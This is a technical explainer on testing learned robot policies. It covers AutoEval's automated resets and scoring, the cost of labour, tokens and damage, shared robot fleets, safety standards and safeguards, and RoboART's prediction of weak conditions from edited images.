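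The reset policy is also learned. In less than two hours, a person demonstrates 50 to 100 resets, starting from the kinds of scene left by both successful and failed runs. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tune OpenVLA on these demonstrations by behaviour cloning, and again require a success rate above 95%. For some resets, such as resetting the drawer, a pre-programmed movement is enough.

The remaining safeguards are simpler. Software keeps the arm inside a fixed space and limits how hard its joints can push. It restarts motors that cut out and repeats the affected trials, so motor failures do not count in the reported success rate. Zhou and colleagues also taped the drawer and cloth to the table and covered one sink with plastic wrap so the gripper would not jam in it.

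In a 24-hour run on the two drawer tasks, one station completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 500 trials a day. The robot worked slightly more slowly than a person running trials by hand, so the gain in output comes from running through nights and weekends.

### How closely the results match human-run tests

Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 automatic and 50 human-run trials of each policy on each task. Averaged over the tasks, the Pearson correlation between the automatic and human-run success rates was 0.942, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.015. Both results were better than the SIMPLER simulator's.

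Calculated separately for each task from the published counts, the correlation is above 0.99 for four of the five tasks but only 0.72 for folding the cloth, which also accounts for most of the misordering.

| Policy | Cloth folded, automatic test | Cloth folded, human-run test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Open π0 | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| SuSIE | 9 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| MiniVLA | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
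| Octo | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Open π0 ranked second in the automatic test and fourth in the human-run test. One gap of that size among thirty comparisons could be chance. The near-perfect correlations on the two eggplant tasks are also not strong evidence that the tests agree. Only one of the six policies got the eggplant into the blue sink, so any test that recorded its success would have shown a correlation close to 1.

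The success rates also agree more closely than chance variation would normally allow. On the eggplant tasks, all twelve automatic counts equal the human-run ones, including counts of 47, 38 and 7 out of 50. Even with flawless automation, separate sets of 50 trials would differ by chance, and all twelve counts would match less than once in a thousand attempts. The average gap over all thirty comparisons is only 2.2 percentage points, and a tester who builds a similar station should expect larger gaps.

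Errors by the success classifier bias the measured rate. If the true success rate is p, the classifier recognises a share a of the successes, and it mistakes a share b of the failures for successes, then on average

measured rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, a true rate of 10% is measured as 14%, and a true rate of 99% as about 94%. The measured gap between two policies is 90% of the real gap, so detecting it takes about 23% more trials. Those extra trials are tolerable when choosing the better of two middling policies. But a policy that never failed would still appear to fail in 5% of its trials, no matter how many the robot ran, so this classifier could not show on its own that failures are rare.

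A person can correct many of these errors from the recordings. They need to check the runs labelled as successes as well as those labelled as failures, because either label can be wrong. If checking each final image takes ten seconds, reviewing 3,000 trials takes a little over eight hours, compared with 120 hours to run them by hand.

Resets can also cause scoring errors. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 automatic trials of one eggplant task and found three false successes, all linked to failed resets. If the eggplant stays in the sink after one trial, the next can be scored a success even if the policy does nothing.

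A general-purpose judge would save testers from training a classifier for every scene. Le Fil Robotique's *RoboJev* (2026) describes one trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. It estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from the instruction and ten images of the attempt. On 268 new attempts by a robot of one familiar type, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures was 95.2%, about the standard AutoEval requires.

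### Long runs and overheating motors

A robot's performance may decline when it runs all day. Zhou and colleagues ran Open π0 on the drawer-opening task in nine batches of 50 trials, which took about 11 hours. The first seven batches gave similar success rates, within about 10 percentage points. The rate began to fall after roughly eight hours, which they attributed to overheated motors in their inexpensive arm. They now stop the robot for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool, which takes up about 5% of its running time.

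Zhou and colleagues mixed trials of the policies throughout their 24-hour test, so overheating was unlikely to favour one policy over another. An absolute success rate measured with hot motors would still be too low.

The stations held up better over a longer period. After two months and about 200 hours of use, OpenVLA's results on three tasks were within 6 percentage points of its earlier results, and the classifiers and reset policies were still 96% accurate. The drawer had light scratches, but they were too faint to show in the small images that the policies receive.

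### The claim of 99% less human time

Zhou and colleagues say that AutoEval cuts the time people spend on evaluation by more than 99%. They assume that each of the three daily interventions takes one minute. They also assume that an operator responds within 30 minutes on average during the day and eight hours at night, which leaves an estimated 19 hours of useful running time per day. A person would need about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand, so the three minutes of intervention are 0.3% of the manual time.

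The figure of 19 hours is consistent with an average wait of four hours at night, which is what we would expect if the robot stops at a random moment in an eight-hour night and somebody restarts it in the morning. If every stoppage at night lasted the full eight hours, only about 15 hours would be left. The saving in labour would still exceed 99%, because the operator does no work while the robot waits. Slow responses do reduce the number of trials, which matters to a tester with a deadline.

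Three stoppages a day is one every eight hours on average. If they come at random, the robot has about a 17% chance of getting through a 14-hour night without one. This rate comes from a single day on the two drawer tasks, and a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8 a day.

Setup time affects the claim more. The 99% figure leaves out the one to three hours of human work it takes to build a new station. At the speeds Zhou and colleagues report, 19 hours of running gives about 670 trials, which a person could do at about 1.4 minutes each. The table adds the setup work.

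| Amount of testing | Labour by hand | Labour with AutoEval, including setup | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials | about 30 minutes | 1 to 3 hours | none |
| 1 day (670 trials) | 16 hours | 1 to 3 hours | 81% to 93% |
| 10 days | 160 hours | 1.5 to 3.5 hours | 98% to 99% |
| 30 days | 480 hours | 2.5 to 4.5 hours | over 99% |

A station that takes three hours to build has saved that much working time after about 125 trials, and it passes the 99% mark after about four weeks of continuous use. A laboratory that tests every new checkpoint on the same drawer could easily reach that. The calculation omits the time people spend setting up the policy's server, reading the results and being on call at night.

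### Why unusual conditions remain expensive

AutoEval helps most when the scene stays the same, but searching for conditions where a policy performs poorly requires changing the scene constantly. Zhou and colleagues put a lamp over each station to keep the lighting constant. They acknowledge that the system cannot vary lighting, camera angles, table textures or distracting objects, and that adding this ability may take major engineering work.

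Some changes would be easier to automate than others. A lamp with programmable colours could produce the three kinds of coloured lighting in the DeepMind experiment. Changing the table's height would need a motorised table, and placing a laptop or a trash can would need a person or a second reset policy. Testing with a bystander takes a person's time throughout every trial.

The classifier and the reset policy would also have to work in the changed scene, and both were trained on images taken under one lamp at one table height. The reset policy is a fine-tuned vision-language-action model, like many of the policies a tester would want to examine, so a change of table height that makes one fail may make the other fail too. Blue light could cause the success classifier to label successes as failures, which would make the policy look weaker than it is, or to label failures as successes, which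 would hide a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues started from a large pre-trained model partly so that the classifier would tolerate small changes in the scene, but a tester would still have to check it against human labels in every new condition.

Automation saves little labour when each condition needs only a few trials. At AutoEval's pace, a person could run twenty trials in each of twelve conditions, 240 in all, in under six hours. Building the equivalent of a new station for each condition would take 12 to 36 hours in total. This estimate is pessimistic because one classifier might work for several conditions after some extra training, but automation would have to become far easier to set up before a broad search took little labour.

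Changing the conditions also takes time, say five minutes per change. Running all 20 trials in one condition before moving to the next requires only twelve changes, or one hour, but then a drift like that of the overheating motors could be mistaken for the effect of a condition. Putting all 240 trials in random order would prevent this but require about 220 changes, or 18 hours. A reasonable compromise is to go through the twelve conditions four times, running five trials on each visit, which takes 48 changes, or four hours.

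### Sharing robots between laboratories

Testers can also spread the cost of robots and scenes over many users. In the formula, sharing raises n and u, which reduces each trial's share of the setup and idle hours. Zhou and colleagues opened two of their three stations to other researchers, who submit the internet address of a computer running their policy. The station sends camera images to that computer, receives movement commands back, and handles requests in order.

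*RoboChallenge (2025)* applies the same idea to a larger fleet and a long list of tasks. Users do not have to hand over their checkpoints, which matters to companies that keep their models secret. The interface reports exactly when the camera took each image and which commands are still waiting, so users can control timing closely. The work of resetting and scoring trials moves from the user to the host, but it does not shrink unless the host automates it.

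A fleet in one place is hard to expand. *RoboArena (2025)* notes that layouts and lighting are hard to reproduce across many scenes, that many robots are hard to maintain, and that robots of the same model differ because of manufacturing variation. Its organisers therefore do not require identical conditions. Volunteers at different sites, all using the standard DROID robot setup, choose their own tasks and scenes and compare policies in pairs without knowing which is which. The organisers combine these comparisons into a ranking.

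*RoboArena* exposes policies to far more variety than a single laboratory could arrange, and it spreads the labour across many sites. It compares two policies at the same site, so neither is disadvantaged by being tested at a harder one. But the variety is uncontrolled. If a policy does badly at one site, the cause could be the lighting, table, objects or particular robot there, and the tester cannot tell which without changing one factor at a time. *RoboArena* is therefore better suited to choosing a generally capable policy than to explaining where a chosen policy fails.

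A much larger joint project, RoboColosseum, began in November 2026. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) reports its announcement by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The project gives access to more than 100 robots, from humanoids to small desktop arms, in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation and to publish every rollout, including failures.

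If those are hours of robot time, they come to about 71 per environment. At 2.4 minutes a trial, that allows nearly 1,800 trials in each, enough to test five policies 325 times apiece. That would be too few to detect 5-point differences or to test many conditions in every environment. The published failures could still help people who never book any time, because they would suggest conditions worth testing. O'Shei expects the main benefit to be in training, because training data rarely include slips and dropped objects, so policies do not learn to recover from them.

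Testers can also outsource the work entirely. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation, evaluates AI models and robots on real-world tasks and gives away the software it uses.

However, a shared robot is seldom the one the policy will eventually run on. If the camera is in a different place or the table is higher than in the tester's own laboratory, where the policy was trained, the policy may already be operating outside its normal conditions. A poor result is then little evidence of how the policy would perform in that laboratory.

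### When running the policy costs more than the labour

Until recently, testers could almost ignore computing costs. Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour for its robot model, or about 15 cents for a three-minute trial. General language models cost far more because they process a stream of images and their providers charge for every token, a small unit of text or image data.

Playground reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on the real robots of the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. These totals evidently include the failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject, but the cost per attempt is of the same order as in another test. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov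 (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka and paid about $5 per run.

At $11.50 a trial, tokens cost about ten times as much as 2.4 minutes of labour at $30 an hour. Twenty trials in each of twelve conditions would cost $2,760 in tokens, and comparing two such models with 325 trials each would cost about $7,500. Automating the resets and the scoring would barely reduce these costs. Stopping early and scoring partial progress would help much more, because they reduce the number of trials needed.

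Practice runs can add to the cost of physical testing. In its simulated humanoid test, Artificial Analysis lets each model practise a task five times, then scores it on ten runs in new scenes. The model can keep the notes and code it wrote during practice. On a physical robot, this would mean 15 runs per task for each model instead of ten.

Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best model will complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year, at about $12 each, "purely by failing less". A completed task would then cost much less, even though each attempt would cost no less than before. The total cost of testing could even rise, because telling two policies apart by their failures takes more trials when both seldom fail.

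Using a language model only to help write control programs before the trials avoids most of this expense. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 helped write programs for a two-armed robot but took no part in the physical trials. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of the trials, which covered eight tasks with 30 trials each. The tokens are part of the one-off cost F, so additional trials incur no model fees. If the model later revises a program, the earlier results no longer apply to it, and the tester has to pay for labour and robot time again.

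## Damage and injury during testing

A slow robot arm moving plastic toys across a table rarely breaks anything expensive. Damage adds more to the cost of a trial when the robot is heavy, the objects are fragile or hot, or the policy is running in conditions it wasn't trained on. Some trials also put people at risk.

### What gets damaged, and how

Robot arms often damage themselves by pushing against something that does not move. If a policy misjudges the height of a table, it may keep driving the gripper down after contact, and the motors push harder until one overloads and cuts out. Such motor failures were the usual fault in the AutoEval stations, and Zhou and colleagues found that harsh contact had caused them in many of the 50 eggplant trials they examined. An arm whose motors fail can also drop onto the table.

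A gripper can crush a carton if it closes too hard, or drop a glass or spill a drink if it closes too loosely. Even minor damage can spoil later trials, because a dented box or a wet table changes the starting scene.

Humanoids can also fall over. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeFall* that one uncontrolled fall of a full-scale humanoid, weighing 30 to 80 kg, can destroy sensors worth thousands of dollars and damage motors beyond repair. The energy released in a fall is roughly the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass starts at half the robot's height, a Unitree G1 (35 kg, 1.32 m tall) releases about 227 joules, while the small research robot in *ToddlerBot* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which weighs 3.4 kg and stands 56 cm tall, releases about 9 joules.

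In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly dropped humanoid joints from one metre. Unprotected joints bent or jammed after about 20 drops, and the impacts also damaged the floor. Joints covered in a soft material that stiffens on impact still worked after more than 40 drops.

A robot training for a competition in China hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to the news report *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). An engineer testing a Unitree robot narrowly avoided a kick in the face, according to another news report, *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (iefimerida.gr, 2026). It is unclear whether a learned policy caused either incident.

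*Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's summary of a US regulator's file, describes a 2019 injury to a worker who was troubleshooting a laser. The worker entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and a robot arm then ruptured the worker's intestines. An interlock normally stops a machine when its door opens, so closing the door from inside can remove the protection. Nothing suggests that this arm ran a learned policy, but people who test policies also enter the robot's workspace to reset scenes and clear faults.

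Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, is suing the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also cited a malfunctioning robot that cut a gouge about 0.6 cm deep in a steel refrigerator door, according to KMJournal. Figure denies the claims and says it fired him for poor performance, AllMind AI reports.

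Robotics papers seldom report repair bills, days out of service or injuries per thousand trials, so a tester usually has to estimate them.

### Conditions that are dangerous to stage

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes safety tests on real robots as often "simply infeasible". A tester might want to know whether a policy will put a piece of plastic on a stove, leave broken glass on the floor, or grab a block when a person's hand is next to it. Such a trial is informative only if the policy might fail, and a failure would cause the accident the tester wants to prevent.

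If a policy touches the hand in one trial out of ten, the chance of at least one contact in 20 trials is 88%. By the rule of three, showing that contact happens less than once in 1,000 trials would take about 3,000 trials without contact, and few people would agree to take part in that many.

Conditions that lower a policy's success rate do not always cause harm. Blue light might make a gripper close on empty air, which damages nothing, while a table a few centimetres higher than in training could make it hit the surface at speed. A policy can also cause harm while completing its task, for instance by putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove as instructed. Testers therefore need to rank conditions by likely harm as well as by success rate.

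### Safeguards and their limits

Most test stations start with a workspace limit, such as AutoEval's, which keeps the arm inside a set box. The tester has to adjust the box whenever the scene changes. If the bottom of the box is level with the original tabletop and the tester raises the table by 3 cm, the box extends 3 cm into the table and no longer prevents the arm from hitting it.

Speed and force limits reduce the harm when contact happens. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. An arm with an effective moving mass of 3 kg carries 1.5 joules at 1 m/s and about 0.1 joules at 0.25 m/s. Limits that are too strict can prevent the policy from completing its task. For example, opening a sticky drawer may take more force than they allow.

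Compliant control makes the arm yield when something pushes back. In a simple version, the arm behaves like a spring and pushes with a force

F = K(x_target − x)

where x is the gripper's position, x_target is the position the policy has commanded, and K is the stiffness. Suppose a policy commands a position 3 cm below the tabletop. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the gripper presses on the table with 6 newtons, about the weight of a 600 g object. At 5,000 newtons per metre it presses with 150 newtons, if the motors can produce that much. AutoEval's arms lack built-in control of this kind, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more compliant controller would reduce the number of motor failures.

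An emergency stop halts the robot or cuts its power. This works well for an arm with brakes, but a humanoid falls down without power, as the roboticist Benjie Holson points out in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson adds that a humanoid can need fast, high-energy movements just to stay upright, and these also endanger people nearby.

*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares several ways for a Unitree G1 to fall. Letting the motors go limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. Meng and colleagues trained a separate policy that takes over when a fall is unavoidable, and it cut peak contact force by 68.3% compared with an unprotected fall. An emergency stop that starts a controlled descent may therefore do less damage to a humanoid than one that cuts power, provided the robot does not fall towards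 a person.

A trained supervisor can notice hazards that the software does not check for, such as a cup about to tip over a power socket. But if the supervisor takes half a second to react, a gripper moving at 1 m/s will travel at least another half a metre before it stops. Shi and colleagues note that full-size humanoids typically require a substantial engineering team and facilities such as a gantry crane, which can hold the robot up if it loses its balance.

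When the remaining risk is too high, the tester can replace the person or the hazard with a prop. How well this works depends on what the policy can sense. A policy that receives only camera images cannot detect heat, so a cold electric hob is a fair test of whether it will put plastic on a hot one, provided the hot one would not be glowing. A rubber hand is a poorer substitute, because a real hand moves and its owner may pull it away. The DeepMind team used props to reproduce some unsafe behaviour it had first found in simulation, but acknowledges that props are not fully representative.

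### What the standards require

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation and use in a particular application. Roberta Nelson Shea, who has chaired an ISO committee on robot safety and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, explains the changes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the old edition. Part 2 applies to anyone who assembles a robot installation, including users who build their own from purchased parts. A laboratory that builds a test station around an industrial arm may therefore have the same duties as a professional installer.

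The revision also includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a space with people. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) explains two of its approaches. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person only if its kinetic energy stays below a threshold for pain or injury. The threshold depends on the part of the body, the shape of the robot part that touches it, and whether the person can move away or is trapped against something. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot may not touch a person while moving, so it must stop before contact is possible.

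Separation monitoring can make it impossible to test how a policy behaves when a hand is near the gripper. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 m and the robot about 0.13 m, so the robot has to start stopping when they are roughly 0.77 m apart, before any allowance for sensor error. The robot therefore stops before the tester can see what the policy would do with a hand beside the block. Power and force limiting permits the test, but the robot may have to move much more slowly than it normally would under the policy.

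Part 2 does not cover consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, or the hazards of a mobile platform's movement when it carries an arm (ISO, 2025). Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, so they fit humanoids badly (IEEE, 2025). ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, is still a committee draft. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part on installation is to follow.

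Work on the standard began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which would put publication in mid-2028. In August 2026 China proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards that include mechanical and electrical safety, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

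ISO's published scopes for Part 2 and for the balancing-robot draft do not mention learned policies or set a required success rate or number of successful trials. Limits on speed, force and distance can still protect people from a learned policy, because separate safety functions can enforce them whatever the policy commands. But these limits do not prevent harm that depends on what the objects in a scene are, such as when a robot places a plastic bowl on a hot stove while obeying every limit on speed and force.

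### How safeguards change the result

A safeguard that intervenes in a trial hides what the policy would have done next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tests a software filter that overrides a policy's actions when it predicts danger. Without the filter, one policy succeeded safely in 52% of runs, failed in 44% and left 4% unfinished. With the filter, it succeeded in 57%, failed in 15% and left 28% unfinished. The filter prevented many failures, but most of them became unfinished runs instead of successes, so the failure rate alone would exaggerate how much easier the task had become for the policy.

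How a safety filter intervenes can affect success more than the policy's own skill. Römer and colleagues ran three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle on the table, with 100 runs per task. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs on average. One common filter, which steered the robot away from the obstacle, reduced this to 4% because it moved the robot into positions that were missing from the training data, and the policy could not recover. With a filter that only slowed or stopped the robot along its intended path, the success rate was between 69% and 72%. The braking may not have caused this drop from 91%, since what appears to be the same system succeeded in 70% of runs with the filter switched off.

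These figures measure a policy and its safeguard together. That is appropriate if the robot will be deployed with the same safeguard, but a tester looking for weaknesses in the policy could blame it for failures that the safeguard caused. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes an Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A trial with a bystander would show whether that reaction works, but not whether the policy can continue its task near a person.

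AutoEval's practice of repeating trials with motor failures causes a similar problem, because its score is the success rate only among trials without such a fault. If a share f of all attempts end in a motor failure, and the policy succeeds in a share s of the others, then

success rate over all attempts = s(1 − f)

Open π0 put the eggplant in the sink in 47 of 50 scored attempts (94%). If, as a hypothetical example, one attempt in five had ended in a motor failure and been left out of the score, the policy would have succeeded in only 75% of all attempts.

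Excluding trials with motor faults can also change which policy looks better. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of its fault-free trials but overloads a motor in 30% of attempts, while policy B succeeds in 80% of its fault-free trials and overloads a motor in 5% of attempts. AutoEval would rank A first, even though A succeeds in 63% of all attempts and B in 76%.

Leaving out a fault is reasonable when the policy did not cause it. But Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the motor failures to harsh contact, and under the rule in *Rho*, an interruption that the policy causes counts as a failure. AutoEval's reports do list how often motors needed a reset, so users can make the correction.

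When a supervisor stops some trials early, the policy's success rate becomes uncertain. If 20 trials produce ten successes, four failures and six early stops, the success rate would have been between 50% and 80% had all the trials run to the end. Leaving out the six stopped trials gives 71%, which is probably too high because supervisors tend to stop runs that are going badly. Testers can avoid this bias by reporting early stops and equipment faults as separate outcomes. They can also record the commands that a safeguard blocked, which at least show what the policy was about to do.

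### The expected cost of damage

The damage term d in the cost of a trial is an average over many harmless trials and a few expensive ones. Leaving aside routine wear, it is

d = P(R + H·v)

where P is the probability of damage in one trial, R is the cost of the repair, H is the number of working hours the robot is out of service, and v is the cost of each lost hour. The table works through three cases. Every figure above the last row is an assumption, since published data are so scarce.

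| | Small arm, ordinary conditions | Small arm, unfamiliar table height | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage per trial | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Repair | $300 | $300 | $5,000 |
| Working hours out of service | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Cost of each lost hour | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Expected damage per trial | $1.08 | $10.80 | $98 |

A 2.4-minute trial with the small arm cost about $1.23 in labour and hardware. Under ordinary conditions, damage would nearly double that cost. At the unfamiliar table height, damage would cost almost nine times as much as labour and hardware combined, and twenty trials at that height would have a 33% chance of breaking something.

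For the humanoid, comparing two policies with 325 trials each would cause about $64,000 in damage, more than the $57,000 that Shi and colleagues list as the price of a Unitree G1. The expected six or seven repairs would also keep the robot out of service for about 13 working weeks in total. A laboratory with only one humanoid might find the delay harder to accept than the expense.

The probability of damage is the hardest of these figures to estimate. After 100 trials without damage, the rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, which would mean an expected damage cost of $294 per humanoid trial. If padding cut the rate from an assumed 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, it would save about $78 per trial, so a $2,000 set would pay for itself after 26 trials.

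A tester should set a maximum acceptable risk to people and rule out any trial that exceeds it, rather than count injuries as repair costs in this formula. A low average cost can hide a small chance of a very serious injury. For the remaining trials, the damage term helps decide how much to spend on predicting failures. Avoiding 20 unnecessary trials with the humanoid would save nearly $2,000 in expected damage alone.

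## Predicting weak conditions from edited images

Majumdar and colleagues tried to find a policy's weak conditions without moving the robot. Their method, RoboART (robotics automated red teaming), edits ordinary camera images to show a changed condition, such as a blue tabletop, and measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. It predicts a lower success rate when the images are more unfamiliar. Predictions cannot damage anything, and adding a condition takes a written prompt instead of a new scene.

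### What the tester starts with

The tester has four things:

- the policy π, which the tester can run on any image and may be able to inspect internally;
- S_nom, a set of camera images from nominal conditions, which can come from the policy's training data;
- S_val, a smaller set of nominal images that the policy did not train on;
- R_nom, the policy's success rate in nominal conditions.

The tester then lists the environmental factors to examine. For each factor f, R_f is the policy's true success rate when f has changed. The task is to rank the factors by how much they lower the success rate or, harder, to predict each R_f. The tester runs no physical trials in the changed conditions but still needs nominal trials to estimate R_nom.

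Predictive red teaming resembles off-policy evaluation, in which researchers use recordings of one policy to estimate how well another would perform. In predictive red teaming, though, the policy stays the same and the conditions change.

### Editing the images

RoboART uses only the images from the start of each episode, before the arm moves. Majumdar and colleagues edited them with Imagen 3, an image model that follows written instructions. Their prompts are long and mostly list what should stay the same. To add a trash can, they requested a large can at the edge of the pink mat and told the model to preserve the objects on the mat, their positions and the lighting. For coloured light, they requested an intense tint over the lower half of the overhead image and over the whole wrist-camera image.

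The edit for table height is cruder. Imagen changes the colour of the mat, and the program then enlarges the part of the image that contains the table. The right amount of enlargement depends on the camera. If the camera is 1 m above the table and the table rises by 5 cm, objects look about 5% larger, and an object 30 cm from the centre of the view appears to move outwards by about 1.6 cm. Because the mat's colour also changes, the prediction does not isolate the effect of height.

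Image models often fail to carry out part of an instruction, so RoboART makes four versions of each edit. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares them with the original and chooses the best one that shows the requested change. If none does, RoboART discards the image. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini a shortened instruction because it rejected many acceptable edits when given the full prompt. They collected 100 edited observations for each factor, which required generating at least 800 images, with two cameras and four versions of each edit.

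### From edited images to a success rate

Before it outputs a movement, a policy's neural network turns the camera images into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. RoboART uses the policy's own embedding, written φ(o) for an observation o, to measure how unfamiliar an image is. A general-purpose image model would probably register a person beside the table as a large change, but the policy's embedding should barely change if training has made the policy insensitive to anything beyond the mat.

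The measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

distance(o, oᵢ) = 1 − φ(o) · φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)

Two embeddings that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The anomaly score s(o) is the average distance from an image to its k nearest neighbours in S_nom. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with (0.6, 0.8) for the edited image and (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) for two training images. The distances would be 0.4 and 0.04, so the score would be 0.04 with k = 1 and 0.22 with k = 2.

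RoboART then needs a threshold τ above which it flags an image as anomalous. It sets τ so that the share of nominal images below it matches the nominal success rate. With n held-out images in S_val,

τ = the ⌈(n + 1) · R_nom⌉-th smallest score in S_val

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The prediction for a factor follows directly:

α_f = edited images with a score above τ / all edited images for f

predicted R_f = 1 − α_f

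For example, suppose the policy succeeds in 65% of nominal trials and the tester has 100 held-out images. Then (100 + 1) × 0.65 = 65.65, which rounds up to 66, so the threshold is the 66th smallest score. If 88 of 100 edited images for a new table height score above it, the predicted success rate is 12%.

The rule for choosing τ comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn scores into guarantees. If a new nominal image comes from the same source as the 100 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 35, which has a probability of 35/101, or 34.7%. The chance of flagging a new nominal image is therefore at most 35%, whatever the policy and however its scores are distributed.

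This way of setting the threshold works poorly for very reliable policies. With 100 held-out images and a nominal success rate of 99%, the threshold is the highest of the 100 scores, so it depends on a single image. At 99.5%, the threshold would be the 101st smallest of 100 scores, which does not exist. The usual convention is then to flag nothing, so RoboART would predict perfect success in every condition. More images would solve that problem, but measuring the nominal success rate precisely enough would still take many physical trials.

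### Predictions for twelve factors

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on the two grasping policies from the table-height experiment. Both are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them over many steps into a movement. The plain diffusion policy always outputs a detailed sequence of joint positions. The hybrid policy does so near an object, but when the arm is far away it outputs a single target position, and motion-planning software works out the path.

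For each policy and each of the twelve factors, the team ran at least 20 physical trials and compared the success rate with RoboART's prediction. Including the nominal trials, they ran more than 500 in total. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the plain one. The average error was 10 percentage points for the hybrid policy and 19 for the plain one.

RoboART predicted that the new table height would hurt the hybrid policy far more than a nearby person would, a comparison people are likely to get wrong. It predicted moderate losses from coloured lighting and backgrounds, and small losses from added objects. It also correctly predicted that blue light and the new table height would hurt the plain policy more than the hybrid one.

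Each correlation is based on only twelve factors, so the estimates are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals are about 0.4 to 0.94 for the hybrid policy and 0.2 to 0.91 for the plain one. Both exclude zero, so the ranking is very unlikely to be pure luck, but they are too wide to show that the method ranks conditions reliably. The intervals also assume that the factors are independent, although three are coloured lights and three are coloured backgrounds.

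The results also depend on the number of neighbours k and the number of training images in S_nom. The headline figures use k = 5 and 3,000 images for the hybrid policy, and k = 10 and 500 images for the plain one. Across all the settings in the paper, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy, with a median of 0.69, and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain policy, with a median of about 0.6. With the hybrid policy's settings, the plain policy's correlation would have been 0.52 instead of 0.7. The plain policy's average error was more stable, staying between 0.19 and 0.25.

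The paper gives no way to choose these settings without real results for comparison. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that only a few of a network's features help to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Which features help depends on the unfamiliar images, so a distance measure chosen from nominal data alone is a guess. This may be a bigger problem for the plain policy, whose embedding contains about 264,000 numbers, than for the hybrid one, whose embedding contains 512.

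### How much of the error is chance

Even a method that knew every true success rate would appear to make errors, because 20 trials measure each rate imprecisely. At a true rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.112. A prediction from 100 edited images has its own standard deviation of 0.05. Combining the two gives

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/100) = 0.122

The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.10 at a rate of 50% and about 0.06 at a rate of 10%.

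Chance can therefore account for most or all of the hybrid policy's error of 0.10. Some of the plain policy's error of 0.19 must have another cause, because averaging over twelve factors cancels much of the noise. If the errors were independent, chance would seldom push their average above 0.14. Majumdar and colleagues say that 0.19 is also roughly within the noise of 20 trials, but that applies to a single factor rather than to the average.

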